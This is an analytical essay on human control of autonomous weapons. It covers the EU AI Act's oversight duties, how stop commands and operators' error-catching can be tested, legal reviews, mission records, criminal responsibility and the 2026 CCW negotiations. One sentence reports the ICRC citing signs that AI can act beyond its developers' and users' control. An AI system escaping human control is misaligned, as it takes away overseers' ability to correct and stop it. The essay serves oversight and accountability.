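European law already contains a list of what overseers of AI must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or assess asylum claims. Providers must design these systems so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
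- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article also forbids anyone from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Member states and the EU may waive this rule in policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

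The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not govern the officer's software. Its duties on high-risk systems were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so there is no enforcement record to learn from. Negotiators have noticed the parallel anyway. UNODA lists a side event at the September session that compared the EU Act with South Korea's AI law to see how states could put "human judgment and control" into practice.

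Article 14 matches the conditions for control over weapons quite closely on understanding, refusing and stopping, but it does not mention time, so an overseer could satisfy every item on the list and still have 20 seconds per case. It also requires only that overseers remain *aware* of automation bias, and the doctors in the 2025 trial had all taken a course on using AI. The rule on two separate checks is more promising, because a reviewer can verify that two people did the work. But a second officer adds little if she looks at the same screen for the same 20 seconds.

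### Which conditions can be tested

The stop command is the easiest to turn into a requirement. Engineers can send it from realistic distances, with and without jamming, and record how often it arrives and how long the weapon takes to respond. A text could then require a minimum success rate and a maximum delay for weapons that depend on a stop command.

Examiners could also test understanding by showing operators a series of scenes, asking what the system will do in each, and comparing the answers with what it does. Operators would have to repeat the test after any update that changes how the system recognises targets. The same method gives a practical meaning to two of the deleted words. A system is predictable enough for its users if they can forecast its behaviour, and its explanations are useful if officers who see them catch more errors than officers who do not.

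An army can test how fast its officers can work before they stop noticing mistakes, rather than requiring an arbitrary number of seconds per proposal. Suppose trainers insert 20 false targets into a series of 200 proposals. At 20 seconds per proposal, the officers catch six. At three minutes, they catch 17. The army then knows that 20 seconds is too short for this system and these officers. It should treat the three-minute result with caution, because 17 out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent, and officers who know they are being tested will be more alert than usual. A larger series, with some false targets inserted on ordinary working days, would give a better estimate.

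Information is harder to specify, because no list can anticipate what will matter in a given attack. A text could still require every file to include the time of the last observation, the known civilian presence and at least one source that did not come through the targeting system. The last requirement follows from Douer and Meyer's results, since a person who has only the system's information can add little to its assessment.

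States could agree on methods like these more easily than on pass marks. During the September session, the UN's disarmament research institute held four workshops in which delegates worked through scenarios of autonomous weapons in use. Operators could work through similar scenarios in a test. But States would still have to decide how many false targets an officer may miss before her approval stops counting as control. Like the acceptable risk to the airport, that limit is a choice they can't settle by experiment.

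An officer's authority to refuse a target is the hardest requirement to test. Reviewers can read the standing orders and check that they set no approval quota and require no second signature for a refusal. They cannot easily tell what happens to an officer who refuses too often. A low refusal rate may mean that officers are afraid to refuse, or that the machine's recommendations are good. Reviewers can help distinguish the two with an exercise in which trainers insert false targets while a superior demands faster approvals, to see whether officers still refuse them. The exercise will not reproduce the pressure of an actual war, when a launcher that an officer refuses to target may later fire on her own side.

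## Showing compliance and assigning responsibility

An army can run exercises to learn whether its officers notice false targets and dare to reject them. Foreign governments will rarely see the results, and people who live where its drones operate almost never will. Unless a state can show outsiders evidence that it keeps human control over its weapons, they have to take its word for it.

Arms inspectors usually look for physical objects. They can count the missiles at a base and count them again a year later. Human control leaves much less to inspect. Two drones may have the same airframe, camera and warhead even if only one of them needs human approval before each strike. The difference may be one software setting, which a technician can change after the inspectors leave. Control also depends on training, orders and how long an officer spent reviewing a target file. Inspectors can't learn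 these things by examining the weapon, and states keep most of this information secret.

Evidence about control can still arise at several points, from the purchase contract to the inquiry after a mistaken strike. Delegations in Geneva were rewriting the relevant paragraphs until the last days of the September 2026 session, so the drafts are only a rough guide to the agreed elements.

### The contract and the legal review

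Planning for evidence costs least before the weapon exists, because adding a recorder later may mean redesigning it. A defence ministry can write into the contract that a munition must store the sensor reading behind each match, or that a stop command must take effect within two seconds in 99 attempts out of 100. A SIPRI report examines this stage. Its summary, which UNODA carries for a side event in March 2026, describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. States are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster, which could leave less time for these checks.

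The December 2025 draft had no separate provision on procurement. Officials, the manufacturer and possibly auditors see the contract. The ministry can hide a problem without anyone lying, by waiving a requirement that the weapon fails to meet and classifying the waiver. A state that buys abroad may also never learn which images the manufacturer used to train the target recogniser. It can demand access before it signs, but a small customer has little bargaining power.

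Under the December draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "should" conduct legal reviews. Participants in an informal meeting in January objected that reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By 2 September the chair's wording was "must", but only in accordance with each state's legal obligations. The stronger verb therefore adds little for a state with no legal obligation to conduct reviews. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, expressly relied on this limit on 4 September.

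Membership of the protocol does not reliably show what a state does in practice, though. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

Article 36 of the protocol does not require a state to publish its reviews, so often only a few military lawyers and engineers see them. If the file given to these reviewers describes a weapon for use over open sea, they may approve it without considering what it would do over a town, where a commander may later send it. A one-page public summary of the conditions the reviewers assumed would let outsiders see the mismatch, which they cannot do if they learn only that the weapon passed. The summary need not reveal how the weapon works.

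### Testing in realistic and varied conditions

According to the ICRC, the July draft called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The text that delegations discussed on 2 September no longer included the words "realistic" and "variable". In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the wording had changed to limit testing to simulations, so that no battleground becomes a testing ground. He also thought it unclear what would count as a realistic simulation.

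Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored. Utrecht University, also speaking for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, warned that without the word "variable" a state could test in a narrow range of settings that do not reflect actual use. It proposed "representative and anticipated" environments. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other methods may establish how a weapon will perform.

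A weapon's measured error rate depends on the conditions in which it is tested, as an invented example shows. Suppose a weapon mistakes 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets in open country and 8 per cent in towns. The manufacturer tests it on 1,000 civilian vehicles, 950 in open country and 50 in towns. On average it makes 4.75 mistakes in open country and 4 in towns, so the test report gives an error rate of about 0.9 per cent. That figure is correct for the mix of vehicles tested, but an army that fights mainly in towns would see an error rate nearly nine times as high.

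A weapon that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Those trials cover only the conditions that the testers thought to include. If one company built the simulator and the recogniser from the same pictures, a new model of lorry may be missing from both, and the trials would not show how the weapon responds to it.

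The manufacturer and the army see the test results and choose which scenes to include and which runs to discard. The elements do not seem to restrict this choice much. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained when he presented his revised draft on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would instead ensure that a weapon's use and effects *can* be understood. An army might meet that standard by keeping a good test report on file, even if the commander never read it.

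### Changes after the review

A weapon's software changes after lawyers have approved it. The December draft would have had states review any modification with a "significant" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Later wording referred to a "substantial" impact, which worried Belgium, Mexico and others. The United Kingdom proposed "material", which it called a more familiar standard in legal review. On 3 September the chair announced that he had adopted "material" throughout, saying "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous.

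Adding the word "material" does not settle who decides which updates are material. In practice it will be the developer or the army, and an update may look harmless to both. Suppose engineers retrain a recogniser and its overall accuracy rises from 95 to 97 per cent, while its error rate on one type of school bus rises from 1 to 10 per cent. Someone looking at overall accuracy could conclude that nobody needs to repeat the review. Only a comparison of error rates by type of object would reveal the danger.

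A developer can also avoid review by making a series of small changes. If each of ten updates lowers the required match by one percentage point, none may look material, but together they lower it by ten points. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version they examined instead of the version immediately before it. They need a reliable archive of old versions to do this, and the contract has to provide for one.

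### Mission records and the investigation of incidents

Tests and reviews cover what a weapon can do, but investigators need mission records to establish what people did with it on a particular day. These records need to include the software version, the target profile, the limits on area and time, the information the commander had, and the name of whoever authorised the launch.

Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific institute proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, saying that states should retain records "such as operational logs" that would let them recount and review how the weapon functioned. They wanted to keep the substance of traceability even if the word was removed. The chair did not mention such an addition the next morning. He said the paragraph now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Human Rights Watch reports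 that states then removed the references to traceability, so mission records are probably the weakest part of the agreed elements.

Recovering a record of an attack can also be technically difficult. A loitering munition destroys its memory on impact, and one without a data link sends nothing back. Investigators would have the settings from the launcher but not the signal that triggered the dive. An army could require munitions to transmit a short burst of data before impact, but the transmission might reveal the launcher's position or be jammed. A drone that returns to base is much easier to investigate.

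Under the December draft, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL. Peru was willing to drop "internal", and Ukraine argued that the duty does not lie exclusively within a state's own jurisdiction. The chair's later remark about internal matters suggests that neither view won much support. If the mechanisms stay internal, the army that launched the weapon would investigate itself using its own records. It may never learn that an incident occurred, since nobody may interview witnesses or inspect the site after a strike behind enemy lines.

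### The responsibility gap

Suppose the investigators do find that an autonomous weapon killed civilians. Many critics argue that nobody may then be guilty of a crime. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person commits a war crime only with a guilty state of mind, usually intent or knowledge.
2. A machine has no state of mind that a court could judge.
3. The operator may not have foreseen the strike.
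4. A weapon can therefore carry out an attack that would be a war crime if a soldier did it on purpose, while no person is guilty of anything.

The size of the gap depends partly on the court. The claim about intent is strongest at the International Criminal Court, where Article 30 of the statute generally requires that a person mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. But trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo.

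Few people dispute that a machine cannot be guilty. The draft elements rule out transferring responsibility to machines, but they do not specify which person should be held responsible.

The claim that the operator could not foresee the strike is much less certain. The drone that searched farmland for rocket launchers had about a 45 per cent chance of attacking at least one civilian lorry on a six-hour mission. An officer who orders one such mission can truthfully say she did not know that the drone would attack a civilian lorry. If she orders ten, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is over 99 per cent, and once she has received five reports of burnt-out grain lorries, her claim is hard to believe. A prosecutor would still have to prove that she directed attacks at civilians or committed some other defined crime, and accepting a known rate of error may not amount to either.

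The law already leaves some wrongful deaths without a guilty person, since a pilot who honestly mistakes a lorry for a launcher is not a war criminal. The critics' best case, a single freak failure, therefore doesn't set autonomous weapons apart. But if a pilot sees children beside the lorry and fires anyway, a court can examine that decision and convict, whereas there is no equivalent decision to examine if a drone's camera records the same children and its software attacks. The more such decisions armies hand to machines, the fewer opportunities courts have to convict anyone.

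State responsibility fills part of the gap. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, without proof that any individual had criminal intent. A soldier's decision to launch the drone is such an act, whatever the software does next. However, the state must have broken a rule. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the weapon malfunctioned, there may be no breach and no duty to compensate. Victims also seldom have a court where they can sue a foreign army.

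Command responsibility looks more promising because its mental standard is lower. Military commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their control were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. The drone is not a subordinate in the legal sense, and an operator without the required intent has committed no crime. The doctrine therefore does not cover the case that worries the critics, though it still covers a general who does nothing about operators who deliberately send drones against villages.

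The duty not to use a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit is more useful, because it moves the inquiry from the strike to the launch. An operator who argues that nobody could have foreseen what the weapon would do comes close to admitting that she should not have launched it. If she knew that the recogniser was untested in towns and launched the weapon into one anyway, the launch was probably unlawful, even if the weapon happened to hit a tank.

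A breach of this duty makes the state responsible but does not automatically make the operator a criminal. Governments could create national offences to cover reckless use. IHLYI, an observer organisation, urged states on 2 September to pass specific legislation, since criminal courts can convict people only of offences already defined in law. It also wanted states to consider whether private individuals who design, program or test these weapons could be responsible. An engineer who conceals a bad test result may be more to blame than the officer who relied on the test report, but a prosecutor would have to connect the concealment to a particular crime, perhaps years later.

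Stop Killer Robots (2026) holds that meaningful accountability requires people to have meaningful control over weapons. This is persuasive for individuals but too strong for states, which can owe compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled. A court can fairly judge an officer on what she knew and could have done. If she had neither information nor time, convicting her would punish her for the machine's error. In either case, the court would need the test reports and mission records to distinguish an unforeseeable failure from a reckless launch.

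### The case against disclosure

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. An enemy who learns a target profile can disguise vehicles so that they don't match it or build decoys that do. Training images may show what a state's satellites can see. Manufacturers fear that competitors will copy their work. Türkiye's reservation on source code and training data reflects these concerns. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the reservation also covers proprietary technologies and states' ability to pursue legitimate research and industrial activity.

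The reservation does not mention review procedures, test summaries or records of who authorised an attack, although a state could stretch "proprietary technologies" to cover some of them. Source code would also be of limited use to outsiders examining a system that learned from examples, because its behaviour depends largely on millions of numerical values that nobody can interpret by reading them. They would usually learn more by showing the weapon a thousand scenes and recording its responses.

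Voluntary exchange of review practices is the response with the most support in Geneva. The December draft encouraged states to do this while bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions. The United Kingdom considered this the most valuable part of the paragraph, because exchange can build international confidence in the standards that reviewers apply. Some exchange already takes place at expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons. Australia has convened three of these since 2023, and at the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented their national practices to one another.

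Such meetings can spread good methods, but they provide weak evidence of compliance. Governments choose what to present, and a description of a careful procedure does not show that its reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. States could reveal more at little risk by reporting totals, such as how many reviews they completed in a year and how many ended in a refusal or a restriction on use. Secretive governments can skip the meetings, and Russia already holds that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" at the Review Conference's preparatory committee, according to the United Nations transcript.

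An army could make tampering with its mission records detectable without publishing them. After each mission, it would compute a cryptographic hash of the log, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the log, and deposit the hash with a neutral body. Nobody can reconstruct a detailed log from its hash, but in a later inquiry, investigators with security clearance could compute the hash again and compare it with the deposited one. This would expose tampering after the deposit, but not a log that was false from the start or a mission that the army never registered. Numbering missions consecutively would make missing ones easier to notice.

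### Judging the same scenarios

States can also compare how they judge attacks without revealing anything about their weapons, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has produced scenarios for this. Its *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026) was due in April 2026. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), also from UNIDIR, announced the launch of a "scenario compendium" in July. UNIDIR describes the compendium and the catalogue in almost the same words, so they are probably one publication with a new title.

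*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) sets its scenarios in two fictional conflicts, a war between the states of Alpha and Beta and a conflict between Alpha and a non-state group, the Delta Armed Group. Each scenario starts from a military situation on land, at sea or in the air, and introduces autonomous weapons only as one possible means of achieving the mission. It contains a narrative, a mission with its targets, several options for using such weapons, and legal questions. It also includes variables, such as civilian presence or the quality of communications, each with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version.

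The compendium leaves legal conclusions to its users, who add details of their own weapons, doctrine and rules of engagement. Persi Paoli and colleagues expect comparison to show where states agree and differ without revealing sensitive capabilities.

To measure agreement, organisers would need stricter conditions than those of an ordinary workshop. National teams would have to reach their verdicts separately, before any discussion, and give reasons. They would also have to assess the same fictional weapon, because teams that each supply their own may disagree only about the weapons. In a second round, the teams could apply their national doctrines, which would show how much of the disagreement came from doctrine.

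Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two teams judge 20 cases. One finds enough human control in 16 and the other in 14. They both find enough in 13 cases and both find too little in three, so they agree on 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. But two teams that approve so often would agree on many cases by luck. The expected rate of chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

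κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these teams agree a good deal less than the 80 per cent figure suggests. The score is also only a rough estimate, because it is based on twenty cases.

Which variables change a team's verdict may be more informative than the score. Organisers could change only civilian presence in a scenario, from favourable to uncertain to adverse. If one team withdraws its approval at "uncertain" and the other only at "adverse", both regard civilian presence as relevant, and they can negotiate about how much certainty a commander needs. If one team never changes its verdict, the teams have a deeper disagreement about whether civilian presence should affect the verdict at all.

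Some disagreement will have nothing to do with autonomy. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025) reports on UNIDIR's consultations with states. According to the compendium's summary of the findings, many differences over autonomous weapons come from long-standing differences in how states interpret IHL, which the new weapons amplify. Organisers could separate disagreements about autonomy from disagreements about IHL by also asking each team to judge the same attack with an ordinary guided missile. If the teams already disagree about the missile, a definition of human control will not reconcile them.

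Diplomats may also answer strategically. A government that wants few restrictions can approve nearly everything in a workshop, regardless of what its own lawyers would advise in a real attack. Persi Paoli and colleagues encourage states to indicate whether they are giving a national position, a hypothetical analysis or exploratory reasoning. These labels make it easier to be candid, but they let a government disown an inconvenient answer.

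There appears to be no public comparison yet of how different states judged the same scenario, at UNIDIR's September workshops or elsewhere. In the consultations, states that were not ready to agree on a single legal interpretation still showed considerable interest in concrete compliance measures. Those states might accept common mission records or a common test method before a common definition of control.

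## Existing law, national policy or a new instrument

States can agree on common test methods or mission records without creating a new legal duty, but many governments want a binding rule on human control, separate from the existing rules on attacks. A smaller group, including the United States and Russia, holds that international humanitarian law is already sufficient.

### The case that existing law is enough

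Russia puts this view most plainly. It told the Review Conference's preparatory committee in September 2026 that IHL applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, according to the United Nations transcript. It sees no case for further restrictions and would leave the methods of human control to each state. Israel likewise denies that judgement and control are a standalone rule of IHL. Türkiye said on 4 September that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one, according to another United Nations transcript.

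The United States has consistently opposed negotiating a binding agreement, but its reasons have changed. In December 2021 it rejected such an agreement and proposed a non-binding code of conduct (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still not the right time to negotiate because states seemed to have basic disagreements. In a 2024 submission, the United States said that states expected different outcomes because they did not agree on which weapons were at issue. The expert group's agreed characterisation largely removed that obstacle in September 2026.

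Two months later the United States gave other reasons in a working paper of 4 November, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly.

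All four governments rely on the premise that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which nobody in Geneva disputes. But IHL can apply without settling what a commander must do with such a weapon. Norway reads existing law as requiring commanders to reassess an attack when circumstances change, while Türkiye has reserved its position on whether such duties bind it. Both can therefore say that existing law is sufficient while referring to different legal obligations.

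The American delegation conceded part of this point at the preparatory committee when it said that the group needed more time for "a further elaboration of how existing IHL rules apply" to these weapons. The United States could reply that explaining a rule is different from adding one, but if the explanation is not binding, a state that dislikes it can keep its own reading.

The CCW's history also counts against the argument. IHL already applied to lasers when the parties adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used one. The United States and Russia later joined the protocol, so they evidently saw some value in a specific rule. They could answer that blinding lasers are a narrow category that no army badly needed, whereas many weapons that armies want have autonomous functions.

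The claim about civilian safety is a better argument against a broad ban than against a rule on control. A control rule could let an army keep a very accurate munition but require it to limit the munition's search time and test its stop command. The claim does apply to a control rule so strict that it pushes commanders towards less accurate weapons, like the bomber in Crootof's example.

Breaking Defense also reports an American fear that a treaty would restrict useful technology in the countries that comply and leave the others unrestricted. Every arms treaty has this problem, and a non-binding document would be no better at restraining states that would break a treaty. However, complying states would be at less of a disadvantage if their opponents ignored a non-binding document than if they ignored a treaty.

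### The case for a new binding rule

Austria's main concern is legal clarity. It told the preparatory committee that differing national interpretations could undermine international law, and that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve any of the open issues. Brazil stresses speed. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to an Associated Press report published in the Jamaica Gleaner as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

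On 21 November, the ICRC repeated its call for a treaty, citing signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch jointly argued that states should act before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice.

Support for negotiations grew in 2026. When the expert group's March session opened, over 40 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the week, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number was over 70, partly because a group of African states had joined. By September it was 76.

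Austria's argument assumes that a treaty would be clearer than the law it supplements. But the parties could not keep the words "predictability" and "traceability" even in a non-binding text. Some of the same governments would have to accept those words in a protocol adopted by consensus, where they would be legally binding. A treaty that repeated "control and human judgement" without further detail would be binding but leave much of the present disagreement unresolved.

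The argument from urgency has a similar difficulty, because treaties take effect slowly. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, some 30 years after the protocol on blinding lasers was adopted, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined it. On speed alone, the American proposal for a document that states could apply immediately would look attractive. Supporters of a treaty can fairly answer that the United States wanted five years to write that document.

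### What the expert group recommended in September

The expert group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the agreed elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue. The group's chair presented both recommendations to the preparatory committee. The group did not recommend that states negotiate a treaty.

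Türkiye called the qualifiers in the first recommendation essential to its consent. It accepted the elements only as a "technical reference". Other states may read the endorsement more broadly, but they cannot hold Türkiye to that reading.

Austria regretted the last-minute changes and told the committee that the result was well below its expectations and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It did not list the paragraphs or name the delegations responsible. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. In a working paper for the conference, the ICRC said that a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text.

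Some practical measures remain in the adopted report. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, they include limits on an operation's scale, target types, duration and area, as well as deactivation or neutralisation where feasible. Norway reads "scale" as covering the number of engagements, but other states could read it differently. According to the same summary, an attack falls outside the characterisation only if people determined its timing as well as the specific target. The chair did not mention this condition when he explained which attacks are excluded. If the summary is correct, the exclusion is narrower than his explanation suggested.

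Governments that praised the report also listed unfinished work. The United States wanted more discussion of when and how states should review modified weapons. France named the same subject, along with testing, the practical side of accountability and changes to mission parameters. These gaps concern details that independent reviewers would need to judge a weapon.

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but also a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations. It can be both if the negotiators are free to restore what the group removed. However, opponents could also use the consensus on this text as a reason to go no further.

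### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a draft resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The draft urged the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

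| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the text sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiations |

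The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and those for 2025 from the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The last row shows a committee vote, which can differ from the full Assembly's. In 2023, 164 states voted for the draft in committee and 152 voted for the resolution in the Assembly.

Support stayed steady from 2024 while the requests became stronger, which is good evidence that most governments want the CCW to go further. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a binding treaty, because a vote for a resolution commits a government to very little. By September, 76 states had expressly supported negotiations on binding rules, fewer than half the 163 that voted for the resolution.

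The opposition also changed between 2023 and 2026. According to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the draft in committee in 2023, while Israel and Türkiye abstained. The United States neither opposed the draft nor abstained, but by 2026 both it and Israel were voting against. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China maintains a calculated ambiguity, favouring a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

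### The November mandate

The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with proposals that were far apart. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest timetable. They argued in a paper of 13 November that delegations should settle the remaining issues during negotiations instead of discussing them all again first.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
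|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument, nature not prejudged | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, contains the adopted decision. 日本時事新聞 describes the document from the version that the UN disarmament office posted. The decision tasks the expert group with producing, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the principles and requirements of IHL apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether states need to codify and develop the law. Its report must recommend the instrument's legal nature and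 form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also formally endorsed the September elements.

The decision does not contain the word "negotiate" because some delegations had objected to it, according to the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland. Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that participants agreed on "develop" instead. The Associated Press gives the word as "elaborate", and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian, quotes the mandate as "to elaborate by consensus". RTS broadcasts in French, so "develop" is probably a translation of *élaborer*, the French equivalent of "elaborate".

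The mandate of December 2021, reproduced in a UN (2022) document, already had the group "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", so the word "elaborate" was not a new concession. The parties have asked for a more definite product each time. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they have asked for the instrument itself.

The adopted mandate omits the word "negotiate", but delegations can still bargain over every line, as they did in September. The lack of a decision on legal form is more serious. A mandate for a protocol would have settled at the start that the group was writing law. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews. That is correct, but the group will need consensus in 2028 to recommend a binding protocol, so any party can block the recommendation.

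The need for consensus obstructed the conference in other ways. The parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, could not formally review how the convention was working, and left out the preamble of their final declaration. The final document does not identify who objected. Excélsior reported before the meeting that Russia was fighting a procedural battle to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an earlier procedural dispute, in November 2024, when Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the parties held their annual meeting informally.

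The expert group next meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027.

### How much definition each legal form needs

A political declaration can work with the least precise definitions, because governments endorse it without ratification and no court applies it. The ten measures in the declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 cover the full range of military uses. Measures that broad can guide a ministry that wants guidance, but they give outsiders little basis for finding that an endorsing state has fallen short on a particular weapon.

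Another reason national directives can leave key terms open is that one organisation both writes and interprets them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, but senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and can settle its meaning in each case. Other states do not take part in those reviews, and the Pentagon can change the directive without consulting them.

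A CCW protocol needs to be defined more precisely because many governments would apply it separately. Each would have to know which weapons the protocol covers, who owes the duty and what counts as a breach. Legislatures may also have to turn it into criminal law. Canada could copy the Convention on Cluster Munitions' criteria for exempt munitions almost unchanged, but a statute that punished officers for lacking "control and human judgement" would leave judges to decide what that phrase requires.

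States could put test methods and technical limits in an annex instead of the main text. An annex is only useful for fast-changing technology if the parties can amend it easily. The parties to the mines protocol can discuss changes at their yearly meetings under Article 13, but under the CCW's general rules they amend an annex in the same way as the protocol itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker procedure. If its executive council recommends a technical change to an annex and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the conference of the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. In 2019 the parties added Novichok nerve agents to the annex on chemicals.

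Such a procedure would suit test conditions for a stop command or the contents of a mission record. States would be much less willing to let two-thirds of the parties decide whether a commander may choose a class of targets. That rule would have to be in the protocol's main articles, which a state knowingly accepts when it joins. Switzerland told the preparatory committee that it was open to a similar division, with some elements legally binding and others only politically binding.

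A treaty outside the CCW would have to define its terms at least as fully as a CCW protocol, and supply its own rules on amendment, meetings and membership. But the states negotiating it could choose whom to invite and set their own voting rules.

The 2027 drafters must write a text before they know which of these forms it will take, and words that are harmless in one form can matter in another. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026) objected to the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" as an introduction to the measures for a weapon's life cycle. In a voluntary guide, the phrase merely distinguishes good practice from law, but in a treaty it could suggest that those measures carry less weight than the rest of the text. A government that fears a binding outcome therefore has reason to weaken sentences it might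 accept as voluntary advice.

This also makes September a poor test of the American claim that a non-binding document is easier to keep useful. States removed detail from a text that created no obligations, which counts against the claim. But they knew the text might become the basis of a treaty, so they might have accepted more detail in a document that could never lead to one.

### What consensus does to precision

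Under consensus, a detailed sentence can have almost universal support and still be more likely to fail than to be adopted. Suppose each of the CCW's 128 parties has a 99 per cent chance of accepting the sentence, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. Among 70 parties it would be about 49 per cent. This calculation is rough because real decisions are not independent, since allies often object together and states trade one sentence for another.

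When a sentence is about to be rejected, drafters can delete it or make it vaguer. The group deleted the traceability requirement and made the sentence introducing the control measures vaguer. Disagreement is harder to see in a vague sentence than in a deletion, because the vague sentence may look like agreement until two governments apply it to the same weapon.

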